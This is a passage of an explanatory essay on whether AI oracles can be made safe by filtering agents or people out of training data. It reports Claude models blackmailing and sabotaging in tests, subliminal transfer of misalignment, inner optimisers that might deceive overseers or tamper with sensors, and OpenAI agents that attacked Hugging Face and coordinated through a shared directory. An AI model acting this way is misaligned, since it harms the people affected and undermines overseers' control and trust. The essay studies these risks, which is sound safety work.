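Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents, the AI considers the harmful option and turns it down, while the filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI in such a situation. This result counts against trying to make an oracle safe by excluding agents, since the best of the four models had more agents in its training data than the ordinary one.

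The effect persisted after all four models went through the same training as chat assistants. Under a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training, so models evidently don't just copy the behaviour described most often in their training data.

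These models were small by current standards, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. The models' later training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now common and is a likely source of goal-directed behaviour.

In one variation, they added 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After chat training, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were spread throughout pretraining. So half a billion tokens can noticeably change a model's behaviour when they are concentrated at the end of pretraining. The billion tokens that get through the filter in the leakage sum would have a weaker effect, because they would be spread among nearly 10 trillion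 others.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which LawZero cites as a sign of implicit agency, left open whether pretraining was to blame. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, went back to this question. They considered three explanations for the behaviour of the Claude 4 models:

- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had rewarded the wrong thing by accident.
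- Training for other abilities had spilled over into bad behaviour.
- The safety training had left a gap, and in that gap the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the last explanation is largely right. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat, without the email and other tools that the blackmail scenario provides. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Further reinforcement learning reduced the problem, which suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't caused it. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction usually does.

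The researchers kept the science fiction and trained the model on additional documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. With a large, well-made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

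Training the model on examples of the right action helped less than training it on examples that also gave reasons. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined a similar temptation reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

This is better evidence about pretraining than the original blackmail test, but it's still indirect. A remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, as aspirin does for a headache. Nobody ran the direct but very expensive test of removing the stories of hostile AI from Claude's pretraining data and training the model again. Under this explanation, the gap in safety training is also as much to blame as the text. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

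If they are right about the cause, the mildest rule would remove only part of it. A model trained without stories about AI would still be trained on many stories in which people facing ruin resort to blackmail.

### Traits that travel through numbers

The filters described so far screen texts by their content. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait.

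In the experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue a series such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Then they train a "student" model on the remaining series and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before training, though its training data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open model from the Qwen family.

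But Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random numbers, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). The theory is that a change which makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes how it continues a series. If the student started out identical to the teacher, training it to continue the series in the same way pushes its internal numbers in the same direction as the teacher's, so it comes to favour cats too.

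Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving a model's original numbers unchanged and training a small add-on. When they adjusted the whole model, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, and in 0.9% under a different one.

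Tang and colleagues got the effect without LoRA, in a much smaller model of 160 million adjustable numbers. They also got it between models with different starting numbers, so shared starting numbers aren't strictly necessary, but the effect is much stronger with them. Among students that favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, the typical increase in the probability of naming it was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model. The increase was 0.8 points when the two had different starting numbers and had seen their pretraining data in a different order.

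The researchers traced part of the effect to how often the teacher had used each number. They replaced the teacher's series with numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies. The new series still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the small models, and 5% to 36% in another family of models. The teacher's preference for an animal had changed how often certain numbers came up, in a way no human inspector would notice.

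A liking for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two groups that have passed misalignment from teacher to student in this way. Physics exercises generated by a misaligned chat model would contain no AI and no characters, so they would pass the first two rules. The third rule would exclude them because it filters texts by where they came from, not by their content.

The effect seems much less worrying for text written by people. A human author doesn't share starting weights with a language model, so the strong form of the effect can't occur, and a mathematics textbook is unlikely to pass on its author's unrelated preferences. The experiments also trained students only on the teacher's output, while a pretraining corpus mixes millions of sources.

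Other work on the later stages of training also suggests that judging texts one at a time can miss harmful effects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can give unsafe or discriminatory answers after training on examples that were each appropriate in their original context. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter that predicts how a piece of training data will affect a model, using 1,000 chat examples that had already passed content moderation. The filter led to the least added misalignment on all four models tested, although an ordinary classifier did equally well on one of them. Deleting half of the examples at random was the worst option on three of the four, so the filter's benefit didn't come from having less data.

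### Leaving out AI research

Some people would remove a narrower kind of text, research on AI itself. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, an essay for AI safety researchers, lists what an inner optimiser would need to know to deceive its developers: that it is part of a model in training, how training changes it, how to tell a test from real use, and what the overseers are looking for. The essay argues that a model could hardly work all of this out from scratch but can find most of it on the internet. It therefore proposes leaving out machine-learning papers and the main forums for alignment research, and guesses that this would remove about 80% of the material.

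The essay answers several objections. Such a model would be less useful as an assistant in safety research, but developers could test it first and then train it on the research under close supervision. If machine-learning papers turn out to improve a model's general reasoning, the author would accept the loss. The author concedes that a very capable model might infer the missing material from what remains, but thinks the filter is easy enough to try anyway. A reader thought excluding whole sites was too crude and suggested having a language model search for a few topics, such as how developers will test for deception.

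*We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* proposes that models not be trained on data from after that date. Its author wrote it after AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face, and fears that future models will learn from the reports how the agents coordinated, how people caught them and how their recorded reasoning exposed them. One reader replied that reinforcement learning had caused the behaviour, not text about scheming AI. The reader pointed out that the first agent to send a message had come across a directory made by another agent and realised that others could read what it left there. The author suggests that companies settle the matter by training models with and without the news and comparing them.

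Both proposals aim to remove knowledge, which is what filters have removed most successfully. O'Brien and colleagues' test with the abstracts shows the weakness of this approach, since a model with a search engine could look up the missing papers. The filter would therefore help most with an oracle that has no such access. But neither proposal would make an oracle non-agentic. If training had produced an inner optimiser, the filter would leave it in place, though less well informed about its situation.

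### Removing agency itself

None of these experiments removed agency itself from the training data, and no published experiment seems to have done so. All of the filtered models were still trained on enormous amounts of text by and about people who want things. We can learn a good deal from the results about whether a developer can keep a topic out of a model, but very little about whether a model trained without agents would be less goal-directed.

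Commercial developers have other priorities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content among the material filtered out before pretraining.

Researchers might be able to afford a small, direct test of whether leaving out agents matters. They could train one model on records of drifting balls and flowing water, and another of the same size on an equal amount of data that also included maze walkers heading for their goals. They could then give both models the same reinforcement learning on a new task and measure how soon each began to pursue the reward, and whether it kept pursuing the same thing when the task changed. If LawZero is right that models learn to be goal-directed by imitating agents, the second model should begin pursuing the reward sooner. If both began equally soon, leaving out the agents would have achieved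 little for any oracle that is later trained with reinforcement learning.

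## What could an oracle restricted to physics or biology do?

A developer could build an oracle that has never learned from human writing by training it only on data from a narrow domain, such as protein structures or weather records, instead of filtering the writing out of a general corpus. Leaks of human writing would then be much less of a concern, because a table of air temperatures contains no prose. But people could ask the oracle about far fewer things.

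### Hubinger's STEM AI

Evan Hubinger described a version of this idea, which he called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in those fields. They would then use transparency tools, which are methods for examining a network's internal workings, to check that it isn't modeling anything outside those fields.

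An oracle restricted to physics or biology should be much worse at tricking people, because it would have no detailed picture of how they behave. Hubinger also suspects that modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one, so leaving humans out might make the other safety checks easier to pass.

Those other checks are necessary because a system that considers only mathematics could still build something that considers more than mathematics. For instance, it might construct a second program to help it search for proofs, and that program might model the people who run the computer. Hubinger sees two ways to deal with this: developers could make sure that no inner optimiser arises in the model, or they could allow inner optimisers but make sure that each is myopic, meaning that it pursues only its current task.

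Ruling out inner optimisers may be hard even in chemistry. If a user asks which molecule binds most tightly to a certain protein, the model probably has to search through candidates and keep the best, which is already a form of optimisation. Inspectors would have to distinguish this search from a process with its own goals, and do so before that process could hide. Hubinger considers it an open question whether modelling and optimising can be cleanly distinguished.

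He also points out a drawback that his other proposals don't have. Researchers couldn't use a STEM AI to help make other AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about humans and what they want. A STEM AI might speed up the technology for building more powerful AI without making that AI any safer. But he thinks solving problems such as protein folding could bring enormous economic benefits and cures for major illnesses, and that this would be enough for some developers.

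### The case for leaving humans out

Hubinger refers readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for a fuller argument. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky had criticized, wrote it. Their main example is an AI system that designs a city's transit network. They consider how much the system's designers should be reassured if they test it on invented cities and its plans look good to them.

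Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends on whether the system models people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tenth of the plans a system could produce are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows about trains but not about reviewers, they might also approve 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved plans are then good. Suppose another system has learned what reviewers like, so they approve 95% of its good plans and 80% of its bad ones. Only 12% of its approved plans are good. The reviewers are just as careful in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a plan from the second system is good.

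Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that keeping the system ignorant of humans doesn't remove the problem completely. If developers rework the system every time reviewers reject a plan, they slowly select for plans that get past reviewers. But this selection happens far less often than it does inside a system that predicts the reviewers' reaction to every plan it considers.

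They also argue that mistakes could do more harm in a system that models people. A programming error that reverses the objective of a puzzle-solving system leaves puzzles unsolved, but the same error in a system built around human preferences could produce whatever people most want to avoid. Manipulating people mostly requires an accurate model of them, so a fairly small error could turn a system that understands its users into one that exploits them.

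One argument for restricting an oracle to physics or biology is that a system that models humans is more likely to end up with agent-like parts, because predicting what a planner will do can require a search that itself contains planners. Kumar and Garrabrant think the added likelihood is small, so the case for a narrow oracle seems to rest more on its lack of knowledge about humans than on a lower chance of developing such parts.

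### Overseeing a system that knows nothing about people

Critics of the narrow approach object that it rules out training a model by judging its reasoning, which they consider one of the most useful safety methods. Developers can still train the model by judging its results, which can be independent of human opinion. An X-ray measurement of a protein, for example, is the same whoever looks at it. But a model that learns only from results may reason in ways nobody understands, and may fail badly on a new kind of problem.

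Many safety plans therefore have people judge the steps of the reasoning as well. After a hundred thousand judgements, the model will have learned a good deal about which arguments people find convincing and which steps they overlook. So developers seem to have to choose between supervising the model's reasoning and keeping it from learning about people.

Supporters reply that a model's ignorance of people makes another kind of oversight easier, which is inspecting the model's internals. Inspectors of a physics model would only need to check whether it represents people at all. In a model that is supposed to represent people, they would have to separate honest uses of that knowledge from manipulative ones. Similarly, a landlord can enforce a ban on all dogs more easily than a ban on dogs that might bite.

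The two sides weigh different risks, and no experiment has compared those risks. The reply is most convincing for systems that aren't much more capable than people. A far more capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about the outside world, and it might learn about people quickly. Its ignorance would then no longer protect its developers, and they would have no history of supervising its reasoning to rely on. General reasoning may also be much harder to learn from scratch than from examples of human reasoning. If so, few developers would choose the narrow approach.

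### What narrow scientific models do now

Specialised models already answer some scientific questions very well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. A protein-structure model predicts from the chain's sequence where its atoms will end up. According to *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025), AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and another model, Boltz-2, also estimates how tightly a drug will bind.

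Learned weather models predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its recent state. They then predict again from that prediction, and repeat, so they are simulators in the sense used for language models. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) says that recent models of this kind outperform traditional forecasting systems, which calculate the weather from physical equations.

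Physics foundation models apply one network to many related tasks. Some groups train a network on simulations of many different fluids and gases, then adapt it to a new one. Microsoft's Aurora, introduced in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), does something similar for the atmosphere. Microsoft trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on more than a million hours of atmospheric data. *Xaurora* (2026), which turns Aurora into a generative model, reports that Aurora is competitive with the leading operational weather models and adapts to other tasks with little extra training.

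One of those tasks is forecasting air pollution. The usual standard is CAMS, a conventional simulation that includes atmospheric chemistry. Aurora produces a five-day global pollution forecast in less than a minute. In its developers' test covering June to November 2022, its error was at most 20% larger than CAMS's on 96% of the quantities compared, and no larger on 76%.

Hu and colleagues tested whether Aurora had learned any chemistry to achieve this. They added the same amount of nitrogen oxides everywhere in its input, ran it forward five days, and checked the ozone it predicted. Aurora reproduced some of the known response, in which nitrogen oxides can suppress ozone. But it also predicted combinations of gases that break basic chemical rules, and it predicted that wildfire smoke would fade towards ordinary background levels. Aurora forecast familiar conditions accurately without having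 learned the laws that govern them.

Hu and colleagues also found internal components they could adjust to change the pollution forecast, but these didn't correspond neatly to single atmospheric processes. If researchers can't easily find the chemistry in a pollution model, they may not be able to inspect a stronger science model and certify that it contains no representation of humans.

### A model trained on DNA

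Evo 2, a genome model, is probably the closest equivalent to a large language model among models never trained on language. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it to predict the next letter of DNA. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other living things. It can process up to a million letters at once.

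Although Evo 2 only predicts letters, it can estimate whether a mutation is harmful. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a letter that the model gives a very low probability may well be damaging. Suppose that at some point in a gene it gives the usual letter a probability of 0.9 and a mutated letter 0.003. The mutation lowers the log probability at that point by ln(0.9/0.003), or about 5.7. In practice, researchers compare the probability of the whole sequence with and without the mutation. The scores correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect bacterial and human proteins, although nobody trained Evo 2 on them.

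Evo 2 can also write DNA. When it generated bacterial genomes, nearly 70% of the genes in them recognisably matched a known protein family, compared with 18% for its predecessor. For an organism to live, its genome also has to copy itself, regulate its genes and support a whole life cycle, as *From prompts to genomes* points out. *Evo 2* (2026), an update from the Arc Institute, which led the project, describes a test with bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) in which 16 of 285 designs, or about 6%, worked after further training on related genomes.

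That update includes a finding by Breslow and colleagues that Evo 2 is capable of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Researchers had assumed that this ability depended on properties of human language, but Evo 2 did better at it than text models of a similar size. A fairly general ability to learn can therefore develop from DNA alone. This helps anyone who wants a capable narrow oracle, but it also means that withholding human text from a model and training it on a narrow dataset doesn't guarantee that its abilities will stay narrow.

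Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of the model's training data. They did this because they intended to release the model to everyone and didn't want it to help people design dangerous human viruses. Brixi and colleagues then checked the effect in several ways.

The testers first measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction penalty. It is 1 for a model that predicts perfectly and 4 for one that considers all four DNA letters equally likely. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked, and when the testers tried to make it generate proteins from these viruses, the results were effectively random. Later training can undo exclusions of this kind.

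The exclusion removed knowledge of certain viruses, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed knowledge about biological weapons from a language model. It wasn't meant to remove agents, and Evo 2 learned from the genomes of many animals that pursue goals. But a wolf's genome doesn't record the wolf's behavior, and a model can predict the genome well without predicting what the wolf will do. A model trained on DNA therefore probably has much less use for representations of goals than one trained on text.

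### A ladder of questions

In medicine, a narrow oracle would have to deal with human behaviour. The four questions in this table are all partly about biology, but each depends more on people's choices than the one above it.

| Question | Do people's choices affect the true answer? | Do they affect the training records? | Could publishing the forecast change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this protein fold? | No | Slightly | No |
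| Will this drug bind to it? | No | Yes | No |
| Will patients in a trial improve? | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Will an epidemic spread? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a protein folds depends on its sequence and surroundings. Laboratories chose which proteins to study, so a model may be more reliable on the most studied ones, but nobody's plans affect how a given protein folds.

Drug binding is also a physical process, but Blevins and Quigley found that a model can predict it partly by recognising which chemists published a molecule. They trained a simple model on ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects, to guess which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule. The model saw only the molecule's structure. Its first guess was a correct author 27% of the time, and its top five guesses included one 60% of the time. Always guessing the five most common authors would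 have succeeded 0.15% of the time.

They then trained another model to predict whether a molecule acts on a particular protein. They gave it the name of the protein and the guesses about the author, but not the molecule's structure. Given one active and one inactive molecule, it would rank the active one higher about 65.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a model that was given the structure. Chemists tend to return to the same proteins and the same kinds of molecule, so you can tell a lot about what a molecule was made to do from who made it.

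The comparison is a little less striking than it looks, because Blevins and Quigley also found that the guesses about authors preserve much of the structural information. The second model may therefore have been using the structure indirectly. Neither model was very accurate. Still, the first result alone shows that the habits and aims of particular people are easy to detect in a data set that contains only molecules.

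The answer starts to depend on human choices at the third rung, the clinical trial. Suppose that 60% of patients who take a drug improve, as do 20% of those who don't. If 90% of the patients in the treatment group take their pills, 56% of the group will improve. If side effects lead half the group to stop taking them, only 40% will. An oracle that has complete information about the drug's chemistry but none about people who forget or abandon their pills can't predict which figure to expect.

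In an epidemic, behaviour can matter more than biology. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others when people live normally, and 1.25 others when people halve their contacts. Ignoring immunity, a single case leads to about 9,500 new infections in the tenth round of transmission if people live normally, but only about 9 if they halve their contacts, even though the virus is the same. People may also change their behaviour because of a forecast, which would make it a performative prediction.

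A narrow oracle could still help with both of the upper questions by answering conditional ones. It might predict how many patients will improve if they all take the full dose, or how fast a virus will spread at a given rate of contact. Doctors and officials would have to estimate for themselves how people will behave. In the epidemic example, that estimate accounts for the whole difference between 9,500 infections and 9.

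### Asking open questions

Users also need a way to ask questions. Evo 2 takes in DNA letters and returns DNA letters or probabilities, so users can't ask it why a patient is always tired.

People can work around this if they can specify exactly what they want. Brixi and colleagues wanted to design DNA with some stretches accessible to a mouse cell's machinery and others closed. They had Evo 2 propose several pieces of 128 letters, used two other models to predict how accessible each piece would be, kept the best pieces, and repeated. With at least 30 proposals at each step, the predicted patterns matched the intended ones well. They also spelled out short messages in Morse code, using wide accessible stretches for dashes and narrow ones for dots. Collaborators later put some of this DNA into mouse stem cells, and Arc Institute reports that the measured patterns closely matched the predictions.

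That method needs a score that a computer can calculate. A request for a better battery has no such score until somebody decides how to trade off cost, weight and fire risk, and remembers to specify that the factory mustn't poison a river. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. A system could fill the gaps by learning what people usually mean, but that would require it to model people.

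A developer could instead connect the narrow model to a language model that translates questions and answers. The combined system would then contain information about people, because the translator would have learned from text that agents wrote. If the translator left out an inconvenient result or worded it misleadingly, the user could be misled even when the narrow model's answer was accurate. Experts could do the translating themselves, which would be safer but slow, and only people who can express their problem as a sequence, a structure or an equation could use the oracle.

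### People in the scientific records

Even records without words carry traces of people. Air pollution data does, for example, because cars and power stations cause much of the pollution. CAMS receives data on these emissions as they change over time. Aurora receives only fixed maps of typical emissions, so it has to learn the effects of changing human activity implicitly, as *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* explains.

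Training can reward a model for noticing human routines. In many cities, nitrogen dioxide falls at weekends because there is less traffic. Suppose a city's level is 100 units on weekdays and 70 at weekends. A model that ignores the day of the week does best by always predicting the average, about 91, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 14 units. A model that learns the seven-day cycle makes no error. No natural process in the atmosphere has an exact seven-day cycle, so a sufficiently capable model might conclude that something on the ground follows a weekly schedule.

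Crop genomes contain similar clues. *PlantGFM*, which presents a plant genome model, lists cross-breeding, artificially induced mutations and gene editing among the ways people have altered DNA. Wild wheat drops its seeds when they ripen, while cultivated wheat holds on to them, which helps farmers but makes it much harder for the plant to spread by itself. A strong model of plant biology might infer that something has been harvesting and replanting the wheat for thousands of years.

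A model might not draw such conclusions, though. It could predict the weekend dip just by learning a seven-day cycle, and wheat DNA just by learning which sequences occur together. Hu and colleagues found that Aurora's internal representations mostly follow the weather and contain little that is specific even to chemistry, so it seems very unlikely that Aurora has a concept of commuters.

A model that inferred the existence of people would still know very little about how to deceive them. Pollution records could show it that something burns more fuel five days out of seven, but that is hardly any help in constructing a persuasive lie. Chemical databases reveal more, since they show what individual researchers were trying to make, but not what those researchers would believe.

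Developers could reduce the traces further by using artificial data. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. A very strict version would admit only data that would be just as likely if an alien species, in a universe with different physics, had built the system. This rule would allow games and much of pure mathematics, but it would exclude most of the problems that make a scientific oracle worth building. An oracle can't improve a computer chip without information about existing factories and materials, or develop a medicine without data on human bodies.

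## Could a predictor develop goals that neither its data nor its objective contain?

Knowing almost nothing about people wouldn't prevent an oracle trained only on air temperatures from having a goal. Two arguments conclude that a predictor could acquire goals even if its training data contained no agents and its developers rewarded only accurate prediction. One is about what training might produce inside a real network, and the other is about an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power.

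### How training could produce an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a training program searches for good network settings, but the network it produces may only apply rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues worry about networks that run their own search, which they call mesa-optimisers, because these might pursue goals nobody designed.

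Applied to a predictor, their argument has three premises:

1. Predicting hard and varied data takes general problem-solving, because no stock of memorised answers covers every case.
2. Training may produce general problem-solving in the form of a search for whatever scores well on an internal goal.
3. Low loss in training doesn't determine what that goal is.

If all three hold, a predictor could do well in training while pursuing a goal that nobody chose.

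A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training has no need to produce a search for it. More varied tasks are different, and Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why. They measure the work of finding good behaviour in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N kinds of problem, and each kind needs its own solution. Training could instead spend f(x) of those bits on building a search that adds x bits to whatever problem comes up. Each problem then gets

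(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search that adds 10 bits for each kind of problem uses up 400 of it. With 10 kinds of problem, rules of thumb alone provide 100 bits for each, while a model with the search gets only 70. With 100 kinds, rules of thumb alone provide 10 bits for each, and a model with the search gets 16. The search is better once there are more than 40 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues admit the assumptions behind this calculation are questionable.

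The paper, like Hubinger's later STEM AI proposal, suggests that modelling people makes inner optimisers more likely. But the formula has no term for people, so a varied enough set of physics problems could also favour a search. Narrowing the set of tasks would reduce the risk more directly, because it makes N smaller.

The third premise is the easiest to defend. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so training can't distinguish them. If the doors are later blue, an agent with the second goal will seek red objects instead of doors.

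Training could leave a weather oracle's goal ambiguous. One version might look for the most probable next reading, while another might try to make its forecast and the logged reading agree by any available means. Neither can change the archived readings used in training, so they would make the same forecasts there and have the same loss. After deployment, only the second would have a reason to tamper with the thermometer.

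### Searching without caring about the result

A system can run a search without having preferences about the world. A theorem prover, for example, starts from a set of axioms, tries thousands of derivations and keeps one that ends in the requested theorem. That makes it an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it has no preference about whether anyone reads the proof or whether someone switches off the computer tomorrow. It searches over lines of proof and scores them only on whether they are valid and lead to the theorem.

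The prover would have goals about the world only if its score depended on events outside the proof, such as how many theorems it has proved by Friday. Its candidates would also have to include actions that affect those events, such as requesting more processors. The same search procedure might then give a high score to taking over another department's computers and a low score to being shut down on Thursday.

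The argument about inner optimisers therefore depends on the further premise that the network's search would score events in the world, not just candidate answers to the current question. Hubinger and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap in a footnote. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent goal, but say it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

A good predictor may well need the harmless kind of search. For example, the planner that helped predict the maze walker's moves had no preference about whether the walker reached the goal.

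### Would training keep an outside goal?

Whether a search extends to the outside world might depend partly on the data. A model trained only on chess gains nothing from modelling the world outside the game, and doing so would take up capacity it could use for chess. A general text predictor has to learn about computers, companies and AI training anyway, so it already has much of the knowledge an outside goal would require. This favours narrow oracles, though the advantage comes more from their subject being self-contained than from their data not mentioning agents.

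However, knowing about the world doesn't give a predictor a reason to steer it, and pretraining doesn't reward steering. Supporters of the argument reply that low training loss doesn't rule out steering, because an inner optimiser that understood its situation could predict accurately during training and pursue its goal after deployment.

Critics answer that this reasoning would allow almost any behavior after training. A model that predicts well in training and then displays a picture of a paperclip forever also has a low training loss, but nobody expects training to produce such a model. So supporters need a positive reason to expect training to produce a model with goals.

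They reason that a general predictor already chooses which parts of the input to attend to and which calculations to carry out, and that training has tuned those choices to improve its accuracy. If it later became able to obtain more computing power, doing so to improve its predictions would be a natural extension of what it already did.

But training adjusts a network in small steps, so a clumsy inner optimiser would have to come before a skilful one, and the clumsy one would sometimes mistake training for deployment. Suppose it does so once in every thousand predictions, and each time gives a probability of 50% for an event with a 90% chance. This raises the expected penalty on those predictions by 0.37, or by 0.00037 averaged over all predictions. The increase is tiny, but training would continually act to reduce it. Learning not to plan beyond the question also seems simpler than learning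 to hide the plan.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss two related obstacles to a model becoming an optimiser. Training that works by small improvements may never produce one if a partly formed optimiser brings no benefit. And if developers penalise a model for taking a long time to run, training should favour rules of thumb over search. Memory has the opposite effect, because a system that can store intermediate results can carry out a longer search. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have this kind of memory.

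The critics seem to have the better case when a model is pretrained on a fixed archive, because their opponents have to explain how a goal would survive training while the model was still bad at pursuing it. This doesn't prove that no such goal could arise. Training wouldn't remove a tendency that never affected the model's predictions, though such a tendency would have to develop by accident or as a by-product of something useful.

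### Planning in chess and verse

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network that played chess well without a hand-written search would have to learn something like search. Researchers have since tested this on the neural network alone from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The program normally combines the network with a hand-written search, but the network can also choose a move by itself.

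Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested a network on puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. One of their methods, activation patching, replaces some of the network's internal numbers with numbers from a different position and measures how much the output changes. Replacing the numbers for squares where later moves of the solution would land had an unusually large effect, so the network was using information about future moves.

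They examined only one line of play per puzzle, and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looked ahead varied a lot between positions.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior: Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong and found that the look-ahead still worked, but learned priors overrode it. A network can therefore contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still choose a move by habit, which makes it harder to argue that a network with a search inside it must behave like an optimiser.

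Anthropic reported a kind of planning in a language model in 2025. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the second line, and then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit" instead.

Neither case shows a goal about the world. Leela looks ahead on a chessboard, and Claude's plan covered one line of verse. Planning a rhyme also helps predict a poet's next line, because the poet chooses the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme.

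These systems hadn't learned only by predicting a fixed archive, either. Leela learned by playing against itself, and Claude had been trained further after pretraining. The chess models studied by Karvonen and by Jiao and colleagues learned by predicting recorded human moves, but those experiments tested for knowledge of the position and the player's skill, not for planning.

The closest thing to direct evidence may be the model that Tice and colleagues trained on the ordinary corpus. When it had learned only by predicting text, it showed almost no preference for either option. This counts slightly against a strong built-in goal, but the questions were about an AI character, so a goal of the model's own might not have shown up.

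### World models without goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The theorem doesn't imply the converse, that a good enough model of the world must contain an agent.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate any transition probability P with an error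 of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The observer does this by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot pulls a lever that opens a gate 30% of the time. It must pull the lever 100 times and can aim for either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings", showing its choice by its first move. A competent robot aims for more than k when k is small and switches to at most k when k reaches about 30. From the switching point, the observer can infer that the gate opens roughly 30% of the time.

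For P = 0.3 and a perfect agent, the formula gives a maximum error of 6.5 percentage points when n is 101, and about 0.65 points when n is 10,001. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success, the maximum error is 9.2 points when n is 101. But the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observable environments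 and to less general agents.

The small test environment also shows why the converse fails. A complete model of it is a table of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The table could predict the environment perfectly, but it would have no goals. To turn it into an agent, somebody would have to add a goal and a planner that uses the table to choose actions.

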